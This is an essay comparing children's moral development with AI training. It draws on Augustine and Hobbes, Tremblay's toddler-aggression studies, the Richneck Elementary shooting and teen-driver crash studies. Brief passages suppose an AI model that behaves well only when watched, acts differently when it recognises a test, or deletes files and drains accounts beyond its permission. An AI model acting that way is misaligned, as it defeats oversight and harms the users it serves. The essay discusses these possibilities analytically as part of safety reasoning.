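# Why children's moral mistakes are cheap, and whether AI's can be made cheap

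## What makes a moral mistake cheap

Children learn to behave decently partly by misbehaving. They hit, lie, grab toys and take coins out of purses, adults object, and after some years most children grow into people who do others little harm. Psychologists call this process moral development. It also interests people who work on AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue what people actually want, because parents seem to do something similar all the time without a theory of how they do it.

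Some take this as a reason for hope. *Computational anatomy of human values* (2023), an essay on how brains come to hold values, treats human values as an "existence proof" that an intelligent agent can follow a moral code at least roughly. The psychologist Alison Gopnik argues in *A Very Human Answer to One of AI's Deepest Dilemmas* that we have always faced the alignment problem, because every generation must raise independent beings who share its values but can also reject them. CHAI's *The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022) summarises Quintin Pope and Alex Turner's proposal for how people form values. When something rewarding happens, such as a friend smiling at a joke, the brain strengthens the thoughts that led to it, and many such events create a lasting attraction to friends and jokes. On this account, people's values form through trial and error, which is also a large part of how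 developers make AI.

An AI model is a program whose behaviour comes from a huge set of numbers. Training automatically adjusts those numbers, over many examples or attempts, until the model's outputs score better on some measure. According to *From Model Training to Model Raising* (2025), developers of systems such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude usually "pre-train" a raw model and bring in values afterwards. An agent is a model that takes actions with tools over many steps, such as sending e-mails or running programs, instead of only answering. It can practise in a sandbox, a closed computing environment that should keep its actions from having any effect outside. As long as the sandbox works, the agent can fail there a million times and the only loss is computing time.

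A less flattering explanation of why things go so well with children is that adults can tolerate a child's moral trial and error because the child is too weak to do much damage, somebody is usually watching and steps in, and other people forgive what is left. On this view, the child's way of learning has little to do with it. The same errors would be intolerable from a learner with an adult's strength, no supervisor and no second chances, however much it learned from them. Because this only explains why the mistakes are tolerable, someone can accept it and still think that children learn morals superbly.

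A moral mistake, in this argument, is an act that wrongs someone by hurting, deceiving, taking, or going beyond what the actor had permission to do. A blunder does harm without wronging anyone in these ways. A child who accidentally knocks a glass of milk over her brother's drawing has blundered, while a child who pours it there on purpose has made a moral mistake, even though the damage is the same. The distinction is similar for an AI agent: deleting the wrong file after misreading a date is a blunder, and deleting a file that its user had told it to leave alone is a moral mistake. Because the definition concerns the act, it applies to a machine whether or not machines can be guilty. The distinction matters mostly because the two kinds of mistake require different learning. Practice and better eyesight prevent blunders, but they don't teach a child not to ruin her brother's drawing on purpose.

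### Augustine and Hobbes

The observation is at least sixteen hundred years old. In Book I, chapter 7 of *The Confessions of St. Augustin*, the North African bishop Augustine finds sin in babies. They rage at adults who will not obey them and struggle as hard as they can to hurt them. He had seen a baby, too young to speak, turn pale with jealousy and glare at its foster-brother. Augustine concludes that a baby's innocence lies "in the weakness of the infant's limbs, and not in its will".

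He then explains why nobody minds. A baby cannot understand a rebuke, so neither custom nor reason allows one. Mothers and nurses have their remedies for calming it. Adults put up with the faults, which he insists are real and not even small, "because they will vanish as age increases"; nobody would tolerate them in an older person. His account contains most of the modern claim, including the weak learner, the attendants and the leniency. But people are lenient with babies because they have seen a great many outgrow these faults, and nobody has comparable experience with a new kind of AI model.

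Thomas Hobbes made the same point in a political argument. Critics said his view that people must fear one another made human beings wicked by nature. In the preface to *De Cive* (published in English in 1651), he replies that children cry and sometimes strike their parents when they don't get all they ask for, yet are free of guilt, "first, because they cannot hurt", and next because they lack the free use of reason and so have no duties yet. He says they become wicked in the proper sense if they go on in the same way once they have the power to do harm. He calls the wicked man "almost the same thing" as a child who has grown "strong and sturdy".

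Augustine wanted to show that sin is there from the start of life, and Hobbes wanted to clear human nature of a charge, so both were writing about guilt rather than how much harm a child's errors do. Neither offers more evidence than everyday observation. But their idea that the same conduct can be trivial or terrible, depending on the strength of whoever does it, carries over to this question. Hobbes also names power and reason, which in a child grow more or less together over fifteen or twenty years. Nothing guarantees that timetable for an AI agent, which can be given access to a company's bank account in its first week of work.

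Jean-Jacques Rousseau took up Hobbes's sturdy child a century later. According to *Stalking Puer Robustus* (2013), a chapter on the two philosophers, he dropped the word "almost" from Hobbes's sentence to signal that he meant to give a better account of both human strength and human malice. In *Emile* (1762), his book on education, Rousseau writes that a man born big and strong would have no use for his strength until he had learned to use it, and that it would even harm him, because it "would keep others from thinking of aiding him". Rousseau worries that the strong newborn would starve, but his remark also connects two parts of the modern claim, since visible weakness is one of the things that prompt a supervisor to help. A learner that looks competent may get less supervision than it needs.

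Gopnik (2020) argues in *Childhood as a solution to explore–exploit tensions* that a long childhood lets people try things out before they have to perform. The tension is like choosing between a reliable restaurant and an unknown one, which may be worse, but you have to go there to find out. Exploring early is worthwhile because that is when the learner knows least and has the most time left to use what it finds. A protected child can explore without depending on the results to survive. Chimpanzees produce as much food as they eat by about the age of seven, while human children, even among foragers, can't support themselves until they are at least fifteen.

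Gopnik's account applies only partly to moral mistakes. The exploration she describes is mainly a search for new information and new ideas about how the world works, so most of the errors in it are blunders rather than moral mistakes. The protection she describes also shields the child from the world, whereas a cheap moral mistake requires something to shield other people from the child. The two kinds of protection are easy to confuse because parents usually provide both at once. "Cheap" here refers only to the harm done to the mistake's victims, and keeping that harm small takes parents years of feeding and watching the child.

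### The sum

A rough formula makes the claim easier to apply outside the nursery:

**cost = number of mistakes × harm per mistake × share not repaired**

Harm per mistake is the damage one mistake does before someone steps in. Repair covers whatever makes up for the loss afterwards, such as returning the toy or restoring a file from a backup. A mistake is reversible if people can undo it at acceptable cost, and if undoing it is expensive, the sum includes that expense too. We use money to measure things that have no obvious price, like pain or lost trust, so the results are useful mainly for comparison.

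In an invented example, a weak learner makes 5,000 moral mistakes a year, each doing $2 of harm, and the people around it repair 90% of the damage. That leaves 5,000 × $2 × 0.1, or $1,000, of lasting harm a year. A powerful learner makes only 5 mistakes a year, each doing $100,000 of harm, and others repair half of the damage. That leaves 5 × $100,000 × 0.5, or $250,000. The powerful learner makes a thousandth as many mistakes but does 250 times as much lasting harm, and just one of its mistakes does as much as the weak learner does in fifty years.

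Unlike a child, an AI model can run as many copies at once, and if those copies share a fault, each can make the same mistake before anyone corrects it. The total cost is then the cost of one mistake multiplied by the number of copies that make it. With 250 copies of the weak learner, the yearly cost also reaches $250,000, even though each mistake is no worse than before.

Even if a learner's typical mistake is small, the total damage can be large. Suppose that one of the weak learner's 5,000 mistakes does $1 million of damage that nobody can repair. The total rises from $1,000 to about $1,001,000. For mistakes to be cheap, someone must also have prevented the rare large ones. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano includes a similar condition in what he calls a low-stakes setting, where no small number of decisions matters much.

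The everyday explanation of why children's moral mistakes are cheap lists weakness, supervision and forgiveness, but only the first two reduce the harm to the victim. Weakness lowers the harm per mistake. Supervision also lowers it when an adult stops a child before the second blow, and it helps with repair because nobody can mend damage that nobody has noticed. Forgiveness is not in the formula because it changes how the child is punished, not how much the victim is harmed. If a boy throws a stone through a neighbour's window, the neighbour loses the price of the glass whether the boy gets a smack, a talk or nothing. The neighbour's loss becomes small only if somebody else pays, usually the boy's parents.

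Forgiveness determines whether the learner gets another try. A school that expelled children for their first lie would teach few of them honesty. Forgiveness can also change the other terms indirectly. A child who expects it may own up sooner, which helps with repair, or may lie more often because lying has become safe.

### Inborn dispositions

A rival explanation starts from the child's brain. In *Can't we just train it to act like a human?*, from the online companion to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares reject the proposal to raise an AI like a child. Babies lack many adult behaviours, they write, but they are not blank slates. People respond to kindness, scolding or a kindergarten as they do because of how human brains work, and an AI placed in the same kindergarten would respond differently. Even a model that has learned to imitate people need not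 have the traits it imitates, just as an AI that imitates a drunk does not become drunk.

In a chatroom conversation with the blogger Scott Alexander, Yudkowsky repeats an older analogy of his for this. Some animals grow thicker fur in cold weather. The instructions for growing it are in the animal, not in the cold. An animal needs more inborn machinery to grow a coat in response to cold than to grow one regardless, and a different species in the same cold may grow nothing. Yudkowsky says upbringing works on children in the same way, by selecting from a "prespecified parts list" that evolution supplied.

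He also gives a rough reason why an AI would lack the list. The human genome has 3 billion letters, each one of four, which comes to about 750 megabytes. He guesses that 90% of that is junk and that a tenth of the rest concerns the brain's wiring, which would have left evolution about 7.5 megabytes to specify a brain with 100 trillion connections. So little space favours simple tricks that reuse existing parts. Sympathy may come from one such trick, in which our ancestors predicted other people by using their own brains as a model. *Human Values Are Contingent*, also from the book's companion site, suggests that this may be why we wince when someone drops a rock on their toe. Training an AI model adjusts a far larger set of numbers by a different method, and need not produce the same trick.

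Yudkowsky and Soares cite the Soviet Union's failure to produce a selfless New Soviet Man as evidence that people are not infinitely malleable. This evidence is weak, because the attempt was not a controlled experiment and could have failed for many reasons. Steven Byrnes, who studies how the brain's reward signals might inform AI design, has a better argument. In *Heritability, Behaviorism, and Within-Lifetime RL*, he accepts that children learn by trial and error but denies that parents control what counts as success, because the reward comes from the child's own brain. A child who enjoys defiant thoughts gets that enjoyment perhaps 3,000 times a day, exactly when the thought occurs. Parental praise comes a few times a day, often reinforces the wrong thing, and may not please the child at all. Byrnes adds that people go on learning as adults, and that differences in parenting, apart from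 abuse and neglect, have little effect on adult personality. If he is right, much of what looks like a lesson carried over from childhood is the same inborn reward operating in new surroundings.

Byrnes pressed this point in the comments on the forum post *Nature < Nurture for AIs*. He wrote that most children learn to play well with others because they have an innate desire to play, whereas a chess program raised by a loving family would still only pursue chess. The post's author replied that the right set-up could supply the motive. In a "kindergarten phase", language models could exchange messages that help each of them predict its own training text, and the others would stop writing to any model that was not honest and efficient. Byrnes answered that this would not be a childhood, because such models have already learned from an internet's worth of human writing. He is surely right, but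 that writing includes millions of accounts of people being kind, cruel and sorry, so a language model starts from somewhere quite different than a chess program does.

Researchers still disagree about how much of human decency depends on special inborn mechanisms. Beren Millidge argues, in Conjecture's *Empathy as a natural consequence of learnt reward models*, that feeling another's emotions as one's own did not have to evolve for its social benefits, because it results from the ordinary way brains learn what is rewarding. *Against empathy-by-default* replies that a brain can easily attach different feelings to similar situations, just as a person can like feta and dislike tofu, so it could learn to respond differently to its own pain and someone else's. If Millidge is right, an AI might develop some empathy without anyone designing it. If not, someone has to program the motive, and *Notes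 on technical alignment via human-like social drives* says that what code would do this is an unsolved problem.

### Cost and result

These explanations are compatible because they answer different questions. Weakness, supervision and repair explain why children's mistakes do little harm while they learn, and inborn dispositions explain why children tend to become decent adults. A child's mistakes can do little harm even if the child turns out badly. In Alexander's example, most children whose parents punish them for stealing develop a real aversion to theft, while a few, the sociopaths, learn only not to get caught. As toddlers, both groups did about equally little harm. The opposite case is Hobbes's sturdy child with a good heart, who would become a decent adult but might break several arms first.

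An AI developer therefore has two separate problems, limiting the harm a model's mistakes do and giving the model good dispositions. A model trained in a perfect sandbox, where every mistake is harmless, could still learn to behave well only when it is being watched. Even a model with excellent dispositions could empty a customer's account while it was still learning what customers object to.

The two explanations overlap at one point, which Alexander raises in the same conversation. Suppose a five-year-old steals a cookie, and his brain weighs two rules, "never steal" and "don't steal if you'll get caught". He is clumsy enough to get caught even when he is sure he won't be, so he settles on the simpler rule and never goes back to test it. Yudkowsky thinks this is wrong about humans, because they have built-in equipment for dealing with cheating, and he points out that children do test what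 they can get away with. He also wonders, while disclaiming any expertise, whether a child who never faces unpleasant consequences might settle into the habits of a spoiled aristocrat. But if Alexander is even partly right, a child's weakness not only keeps his thefts small but also makes them fail often enough that he learns honesty works better. A learner that was good at hiding its thefts would miss that lesson, even in a sandbox where they harmed no one.

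## Toddlers who hit, and children who find a gun

Toddlers often attack other people but injure almost nobody, as we would expect if weakness keeps children's moral mistakes from doing much harm. Richard Tremblay, a psychologist at the University of Montreal, spent decades studying how often children hit, bite and kick, and found that they do it most between the ages of about two and four.

Crime records, by contrast, suggest that violence begins in adolescence, but they cover only people old enough to face charges and so omit a three-year-old who bites his sister. Tremblay (2006), in *Prevention of Youth Violence*, traces the usual view to Adolphe Quetelet, who in 1833 published the first curves of crime by age, using French court statistics. In these curves, violence climbs steeply during adolescence, peaks in early adulthood and declines into old age, and more recent records have the same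 shape. The World Health Organization accordingly wrote in 2002 that most young people who become violent had shown little sign of it as children. To find out how younger children behave, researchers have to ask parents and teachers, or watch the children themselves.

### How often small children use force

*Physical Aggression During Early Childhood* (Tremblay, Nagin and colleagues, 2004) recruited 572 families with a five-month-old baby, sampled at random from the Quebec birth register, and followed 504 of the children until the age of three and a half. When the children were 17, 30 and 42 months old, interviewers asked the mothers how often their child hit, bit or kicked; fought; and bullied others. Each answer scored 0 for "never", 1 for "sometimes" or 2 for "often", so a child's total could range from 0 to 6.

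A statistical model then sorted the children into groups whose scores changed in similar ways as they grew. About 28% of the children showed little or no physical aggression at any age. Another 58% showed a modest amount and 14% showed a lot, and aggression rose in both of these groups over the two years. The study ended too early to show the decline, so the evidence for it has to come from other children.

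Toddlers hit often. Mothers of 1,195 children in ten parts of the United States rated their children's aggression between the ages of two and nine, and the ratings fell substantially over that period. *Los orígenes de la violencia de los jóvenes* (Tremblay, 2003) reports on a random sample of 16,038 Canadian children aged four to eleven, in which the four-year-olds were the most physically aggressive and the eleven-year-olds the least. The 2003 article puts the peak in the third year of life, while the 2006 article has aggression rising until 48 months.

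The best-known of these studies followed 1,037 boys from poor districts of Montreal from kindergarten to age 15. Teachers, rather than mothers, rated the boys. About 17% hardly ever used force. Just over half started at a low level of force and declined, 28% started at a high level and declined, and only 4%, or about forty boys, started high and stayed there. No group became violent after age six and stayed violent.

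Mothers' reports have weaknesses. In the Quebec study, mothers' answers to the three questions were not very consistent with one another at 17 months, with an internal consistency of 0.55, where 1 would be perfect agreement. This rose to 0.76 by 42 months. Mothers and fathers agreed only moderately about the same child. Tremblay and colleagues also note that a mother who notices every bite may be more willing to report her own smoking or family quarrels, which would make those problems look more closely connected to aggression than they are.

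Mothers can forget within about a year when their child started hitting people. Some said at the 17-month interview that it had already started, then said at 30 months that it had started after 17 months. This may partly explain why parents of aggressive teenagers tend to say that the trouble began only a year or two ago.

Mothers may also judge "often" differently depending on the child's age. A mother might say that a nine-year-old who hits someone every week does it often, and that a two-year-old who does it every day does it sometimes. If so, the real decline is even steeper than the ratings suggest. Teachers, other children and the children themselves report the same downward trend from school age, so it is unlikely to result from how mothers use the word.

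In one study of children filmed in day care, a quarter of two-year-olds' social interactions involved physical aggression. *Prosocial and Aggressive Behavior*, a longitudinal study, cites five observational studies of 323 toddlers in total. Over 70% tugged at another child's toy at least once, at an average rate of 3.3 times an hour, and half hit or pushed another child, at an average of 1.6 times an hour. In the Quebec survey, mothers said that 70% of 17-month-olds took things from other people, but only 15% hit them, and fewer than 1% hit them often. Nearly all toddlers seem to grab things, but only a minority hit often, even at the age when hitting is most common.

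### Whether toddlers mean it

A blow is a moral mistake only if it wrongs someone, and it isn't obvious that a one-year-old's blows do. *Most acts of aggression by toddlers are unprovoked* (Jarrett, 2015) describes a study by Audun Dahl, a psychologist at the University of California, Santa Cruz. Dahl filmed 26 infants at home with their mother and a sibling, for two and a half hours at a time, when they were 14, 19 and 24 months old. Of the times an infant used force on someone, 49% were unprovoked, 43% were provoked, for instance by someone taking a toy, and 8% were accidents. The infants hit their parents most often, then their siblings, then the pets.

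Dahl also interviewed 74 mothers of infants aged 11 to 24 months about a recent time when their child had hurt someone. In 76% of their stories, the act was unprovoked and the child showed no distress. That is well above the 49% in the filmed incidents, perhaps because mothers are more likely to remember an unprovoked bite than one that followed a fight over a toy.

Most of the unprovoked acts looked like exploration or a bid for attention. A few were clumsy affection, such as hitting the dog on the head when the infant probably wanted to stroke it. Cheerful infants committed more unprovoked acts. Dahl avoids the word "aggression" because it implies a wish to harm, which he thinks is difficult or impossible to establish at this age. Hitting the dog by mistake is a blunder, while hitting someone to get a toy back is at least the beginning of a moral mistake. Many acts fall in between, since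 the child means to hit but may not yet understand that it hurts.

Many of these infants didn't know there was any reason to hold back, so they were not restraining themselves out of concern for others, but it would also be wrong to call them wicked. In Dahl's recordings, unprovoked force peaked at about 18 months and then fell, as one would expect if infants were learning that other people feel pain. Provoked force kept rising until the recordings ended at 24 months. By then the children wanted more things and were still bad at controlling their anger.

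### Frequency against harm

Court records and Tremblay's findings, side by side, look roughly like this:

| Age | How often people use force | Violent crime in court records |
|---|---|---|
| Under 2 | Rising | None |
| 2 to 4 | Highest | None |
| 5 to 11 | Falling | Almost none |
| 12 to 17 | Still falling for most | Rising steeply |
| Early adulthood | Still falling | Highest |
| Later | Falling | Falling |

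Two-year-olds attack people more often than older and more dangerous children do, so good values can't explain why so few of their victims need a doctor. The reason must be that each attack does little damage. In the formula for the total harm from mistakes, the number of mistakes is at its highest just when the total is close to its lowest, so the harm per mistake must be tiny.

Tremblay writes that two-year-olds are fortunately too small for their aggression to be a major threat to the public, and he quotes Augustine and Hobbes making the same point before him. A boy's hardest punch at 17 will probably do more damage than his hardest punch at six. Tremblay asks whether we should say that a boy "became violent" in adolescence if he hit someone only once but killed them.

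Tremblay deliberately counts how often children use force and leaves out what it does to the victim. This weakens the comparison, because there is no matching curve of injuries by age and court records are a poor substitute. Tremblay argues that crime seems to rise in adolescence because the police then begin arresting people who have been hitting others since kindergarten. He is probably right about part of the rise, but violent crime keeps rising for years after courts begin to try young people, while most of them use force less and less. Either the acts become more serious or the police take them more seriously, and greater physical strength would contribute to both.

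Supervision is harder to rule out. Two-year-olds are weak, but they are also hardly ever alone, and the studies of frequency can't separate the two effects. Adults also seem to be more lenient with weaker children. Tremblay and colleagues suggest that parents punish an older child more severely for hitting a younger one than they punish a younger child for hitting an older one, because the older child is more likely to cause an injury.

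Whether a child is too weak to do serious harm also depends on the victim. In 1993 two ten-year-old boys in Liverpool took a two-year-old from his mother in a shopping centre and beat him to death. They would have been little danger to a grown man, but the two-year-old was far weaker than they were, and no adult was with them. Dahl's infants mostly hit their parents, who are among the people a small child is least able to injure.

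### Learning before strength

Children's weakness would only delay the damage if they never learned to stop hitting. Most do learn, sometime between nursery and secondary school, and they stop before they are strong enough for hitting to be dangerous, even though it worked quite well for getting toys.

Tremblay describes the lessons as fairly ordinary. Most fights between toddlers are over objects. A child who hits to get a toy soon discovers that the other child hits back and that adults won't tolerate hitting. Eventually the child learns to wait for the toy or ask for it. It helps that the other child is usually about the same size, because a much stronger toddler would win more of these fights and have less reason to try another method.

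*Mothers' Insistence when Prohibiting Infants from Harming Others in Everyday Interactions* (Dahl, 2016) used home observations of 26 families to compare how mothers react to different kinds of misbehaviour. When infants used force on someone, mothers gave more direct commands and physically intervened more often than when infants did something inconvenient or risky to themselves. Mothers were also less likely to distract the child, soften the message or give way. Infants complied most, and protested least, when their mothers were stopping them from hurting someone. Infants therefore get an unusually clear signal about hurting people well before their second birthday, though their immediate obedience doesn't show that they have learned a rule.

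Children also become less aggressive partly because they learn to talk, which gives them another way to get things, and because they get better at holding back impulses. In a Swedish study that Tremblay cites, boys' language skills between 18 and 24 months helped to predict which of them would commit crimes as adults. *The Role of Inhibitory Control, Attention and Vocabulary in Physical Aggression Trajectories* (van Adrichem, Huijbregts and colleagues, 2020) followed 182 Dutch mothers and their children as the children grew from 12 to 30 months old. Physical aggression was already falling in some children and rising in others, and it stayed high throughout in a third group. Differences this early make it less likely that aggression starts only with school, friends or television. We can't tell from them how much is upbringing and how much is inborn, but Tremblay cites twin research in which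 genes contributed substantially to how aggressive children were at 18 months.

How often a child hits also depends on his circumstances. In the Quebec sample, having young siblings multiplied a child's odds of being in the high-aggression group by about four, more than any other single factor. A child with no one to hit will hit less, whatever his character. Likewise, if a test gives no opportunity to misbehave, a low rate of misbehaviour on it isn't evidence of good character.

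Children's kindness also grows less than the fall in hitting suggests. In the big Canadian sample, physical aggression went down between the ages of four and eleven, but indirect aggression, such as saying nasty things behind someone's back or persuading others to dislike them, went up. Girls did more of it than boys at every age. So part of what children learn is to hurt people in ways that adults are less likely to notice or punish, though these ways also cause fewer physical injuries.

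Children's weakness gives them time to learn. A child who starts hitting at one and has mostly stopped by ten has had nine years to practice restraint in a body that couldn't do much damage. Several protections then disappear at once in adolescence. Tremblay notes that young people become stronger, get better at concealing their intentions, spend more time away from adults, and have money and transport. Someone who has learned restraint by then can be trusted with most of this new strength and freedom.

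The 4% of Montreal boys whose aggression never declined show what happens when children don't outgrow it before they can do serious harm. At 15 and 17 they reported more serious violence than any other group, and they were the most likely to have a conviction before 18. Teachers' ratings suggest that they were doing at 15 roughly what they had done at six, when it was tolerable in a kindergarten. The sample contains no girls and no boys from richer districts, so the percentage may not hold elsewhere, though Tremblay estimates from several studies that between 3 and 5% of people remain highly aggressive from the preschool years to adolescence.

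### The shooting at Richneck Elementary School

A child with a gun can kill as an adult can, but lacks an adult's years of practice. On January 6, 2023, a six-year-old boy at Richneck Elementary School in Newport News, Virginia, shot his first-grade teacher, Abby Zwerner, as she sat at a reading table. His mother had left the pistol unsecured in her purse, and he took it to school in his backpack.

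The bullet went through Zwerner's left hand into her chest and stopped two centimetres from her aorta, according to Virginia Lawyers Weekly's *Million Dollar Verdicts of 2025* (2026). She spent nearly two weeks in hospital and needed six operations. She has never regained full use of the hand, and the bullet is still in her chest, according to the Associated Press' *A former teacher shot by student, 6, wins $10M jury verdict*.

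The shooting could easily have been worse. Fifteen other children were in the room, and prosecutors counted eight bullets. Neither the child's weakness nor supervision had limited the harm, but by luck the gun jammed, according to Campus Safety Magazine's *Richneck School Shooting Report* (2024).

School staff had been filling in disciplinary forms about the boy's violent behaviour since 2021. A special grand jury concluded that the school should have removed him from its rolls after he choked another teacher. Basic lapses by administrators let him come back, as the Anchorage Daily News' *'Shocking' failures led to shooting of Virginia teacher by 6-year-old* (2024) recounts. The adults also had about two hours of warning about the gun before the shooting.

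Campus Safety Magazine reports that on the day of the shooting, a classmate who had seen the bullets warned a teacher about the gun. The grand jury accused the assistant principal, Ebony Parker, of ignoring four warnings in all, according to 13News Now (2024). Levenson, in *Judge dismisses charges against former school official*, reports testimony from her later criminal trial that several staff members told Parker about their suspicions. She had one of them search the boy's backpack, but advised against searching his pockets until his mother arrived. A few days later, she told a human resources representative that she couldn't leave her office to search him herself because of testing.

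Parker's lawyers blamed the teachers who were with the boy. Zwerner admitted under cross-examination that she had heard he might have a gun and still let him go out to recess, and that in hindsight she could have removed him from the class. Whoever was to blame, several adults at the school each knew something and none of them took the gun away, even though the boy looked closely supervised from the outside.

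The law then dealt with everyone separately:

- **The boy.** Prosecutors said he had "extreme emotional issues" and that they would not charge him.
- **His mother.** She pleaded guilty to felony child neglect under state law and to federal gun charges. She spent several years in custody and came out in May 2026.
- **The assistant principal, in the criminal court.** Parker faced eight felony counts, one for each bullet, with up to five years in prison for each. In May 2026, after the prosecution had presented its case, the judge threw out all eight, ruling that Parker's alleged conduct was not a crime. Prosecutors cannot bring the charges again.
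- **The assistant principal, in the civil court.** Zwerner sued for $40 million. A judge dismissed her claims against the superintendent and the principal, which left Parker as the only defendant. In November 2025 a jury found Parker grossly negligent and awarded Zwerner $10 million.

The civil case nearly failed over whether Zwerner could sue at all. The school board argued that she could claim only workers' compensation, the state scheme for workplace injuries. Insurance Journal's *Jury Awards $10 Million to Virginia Teacher Shot by 6-Year-Old Student* (2025) reports that a circuit court and then the Virginia Court of Appeals let the case go ahead. After the verdict, Parker's lawyers raised the argument again, saying that violence is an actual risk of teaching. A judge rejected their motions in January 2026 (WTVR, 2026), and Parker has appealed.

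The two courts' decisions are compatible. The jury decided that Parker had been grossly careless and owed Zwerner money. The criminal judge decided that the conduct prosecutors alleged didn't fit the statute they had charged her under. Neither decision reduced Zwerner's injuries, and neither did sparing the boy. Even if Parker's appeal fails and Zwerner collects the full award, the operations it could pay for can't restore her hand.

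### What a weapon changes

The boy's own earlier behavior is a better comparison than any group of other children. He had choked a teacher with his hands, which the school treated as a matter for forms and meetings, and he later nearly killed a teacher with a pistol. He may have become angrier or more disturbed in between, but a six-year-old with a gun can do far more harm without becoming any worse, because he only has to pull a trigger.

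At the observed rate of 1.6 hits or pushes an hour, a toddler who spends two hours a day with other toddlers would hit or push them about 1,200 times a year. If each hit or push did $1 of harm, the toddler would take more than 8,000 years to do $10 million of harm, the amount the jury awarded for one shot. The $1 figure is invented and a jury's award is a crude measure of suffering, but if either figure changed by a factor of ten, it would still take centuries.

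A weapon also changes how adults have to supervise a child. When an unarmed child hits someone, an adult can step in and explain why we don't hit people. Parents do this often, and it works because the first blow does little harm. With an armed child, the adult has to act before anything has happened, based on a rumour from another six-year-old. This is much harder, because it means searching children who turn out to have nothing, and it gives the child no mistake to learn from. Giving a software agent wide permissions creates roughly the same problem, because its first mistake can do serious harm.

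A three-year-old who finds a pistol under a pillow and takes it for a toy can kill someone without making a moral mistake. We therefore learn more from shootings by small children about power than about morals. Locking the gun away prevents both accidents and attacks, so nobody has to work out which the child would have committed.

The Richneck shooting can't show that weakness alone protects people, because supervision also failed that day. A search of the boy's pockets might have prevented any injury. His history also made him an atypical child. A better-adjusted six-year-old with the same pistol in his bag might have shown it to his friends and put it back, and the incident would never have made the news. Tremblay mentions a small boy in Michigan who shot a classmate dead with a semi-automatic pistol in 2000. These two cases establish that a young child can kill with a gun, but not how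 often a child who gets hold of one will shoot somebody. Estimating that would require counting the children who found a loaded gun and left it alone.

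## Learner drivers with and without a supervisor

Learner drivers help separate the effects of supervision and weakness, which go together in toddlers. A sixteen-year-old driving a car can kill several people in a second, so if supervised learners do little harm, weakness can't be the reason.

Most driving mistakes are blunders, such as misjudging a gap in traffic. Speeding past a school to get home sooner is a moral mistake, and practice seems less effective at preventing mistakes of that kind.

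### Graduated licensing

Teenagers crash more than four times as often per mile as drivers aged 20 and over, according to Weast's *Teenagers*, an overview from the US Insurance Institute for Highway Safety. Graduated driver licensing is meant to let them practise while the risk is low. In the usual American version, a learner first drives only with an adult in the car, typically for about six months. The learner then gets a licence to drive alone, with a ban on driving late at night, carrying a carful of friends, or both, and finally a full licence. Every US state now has at least some of these rules, though most apply them only to people under 18.

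Northern Ireland introduced graduated driver licensing on 1 October 2026. Learners must train for at least six months and complete a logbook (4ni, *Assembly Approves Graduated Driver Licensing For October Rollout*, 2026). After passing the test, they display an "R" plate for two years, and those under 24 face limits on carrying passengers between 11pm and 6am.

The learner stage relies on a supervisor to protect people. The restricted stage that follows requires no supervisor but bans some of the most dangerous trips. A passenger limit also limits how many people in the car one crash can hurt.

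### The first months alone

Pnina Gershon, then a researcher at the US National Institutes of Health, and her colleagues studied what happens when the supervisor leaves. They followed 90 teenagers in Virginia, about 16 years old on average, from the start of their learner's permits through their first year of driving alone. For comparison, they also recorded 131 parents driving the same cars on similar roads. The equipment included a motion sensor, GPS, and cameras pointing at the driver, the dashboard, and the road in front and behind.

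The team counted a crash whenever the car touched another object, and a near-crash whenever someone had to swerve or brake at the last moment to avoid one. In the last three months with a permit, the teenagers had about the same rate of these events as the adults. In their first three months of driving alone, their rate was eight times as high as in the previous three months, according to NICHD's *Teen crash risk highest during first three months after getting driver’s license*, the announcement from Gershon's institute. Sudden braking, hard turns and rapid acceleration became four times as common.

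Crashes and near-crashes were frequent but mostly minor. In *First Year of Driving*, Gershon, Sita and colleagues (2018) counted 71 crashes and 132 near-crashes among 82 of the teenagers in their first year. That was roughly one event every 1,900 miles, over about 380,000 miles of driving. Rapaport, reporting on the study for Reuters Health, mentions only nine crashes by teenagers that were reported to the police.

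The rate of crashes and near-crashes did not fall over the first year, and the rate of abrupt manoeuvres fell only modestly. The researchers point out that teenagers who were learning from experience should have become steadily safer. Sparks (2018) notes in *Does Driver's Ed. Need a Tune Up?* that earlier studies put the period of higher risk at a year or two. With so few drivers, the Virginia study could easily have missed a slow improvement, but it could hardly have missed one as large as the earlier jump.

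### Why crashes rise when the adult gets out

Parents' choice of easy trips probably explains only a little of the difference between learners' supervised and solo driving. The National Academies' *Outcomes of Variability in Teen Driving Experience and Exposure* (2025) re-analysed the recordings of 82 of the Virginia teenagers and found that between 86% and 90% of their practice trips followed familiar routes. Only about a tenth of the practice took place at night. But when the teenagers drove alone, they took an even smaller share of their trips on unfamiliar roads. They also made more abrupt manoeuvres by day and on dry roads than at night or in the wet. However, parents may also avoid rush hour or bad junctions, which these categories don't capture.

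The adult's presence seems to matter much more. During the first year after licensing, the same teenagers drove 8% of their miles with an adult passenger. On those trips, their rate of crashes and near-crashes was 0.28 times the rate when they were alone, with a margin of error from 0.15 to 0.54. The teenagers were no more skilled on those trips. Gershon told Rapaport that parents can keep a teenager's attention on the road, give advice and help to avoid dangerous situations, and that the benefit continues when the parent is presumably no longer teaching. Passengers weren't assigned at random, however, and families may have travelled together on safer journeys. Trips with teenage passengers also had about a third fewer crashes and near-crashes than trips alone, though results from other studies differ on the effect of friends in the car.

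Teenagers also drive better in front of their parents. The odds that a teenager was speeding were 3.5 times as high in the first six months of driving alone as in the learner stage, and 3.9 times as high in the six months after that. They hadn't forgotten how to keep to the speed limit. Most of the increase had already happened in the first six months. Some of it may have come from nervous learners gaining confidence, but confidence ought to grow more gradually.

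The cameras ran the whole time, so being recorded was evidently not enough to restrain these drivers. Researchers watched the recordings, and they would not take away the car keys. The randomised trial *In-Vehicle Feedback With or Without Parent Communication Training and Teenage Driving Behaviors* tested something closer to supervision from a distance. Teenagers in the control group had 101.3 risky driving events per 1,000 miles. Those who received only feedback from a device in the car had 106.3, so the device alone did not reduce risky driving. When parents were also trained in how to talk to their children about driving, the figure was 77.7. Monitoring seems to need someone who will act on what it records.

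### What a good record predicts

Bruce Simons-Morton, who co-wrote the Virginia study, told Sparks that teenagers learn to handle a car in about four to six hours of practice but take far longer to develop judgement in traffic. He thinks this gives parents a false sense of security. Parents who watch a learner drive safely for months are also partly seeing the result of their own warnings. Similarly, developers can't rely on good test results from AI models that behave differently when they recognise a test.

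The record of supervised driving is still of some use in predicting crashes. Ehsani, Gershon and colleagues, in *Learner Driver Experience and Teenagers’ Crash Risk*, compared how the Virginia teenagers drove as learners with whether they crashed in their first year of driving alone. Those who made more abrupt manoeuvres under supervision crashed more. A parent could therefore have got some idea of which of two learners was more dangerous, but still have badly underestimated how often either would crash.

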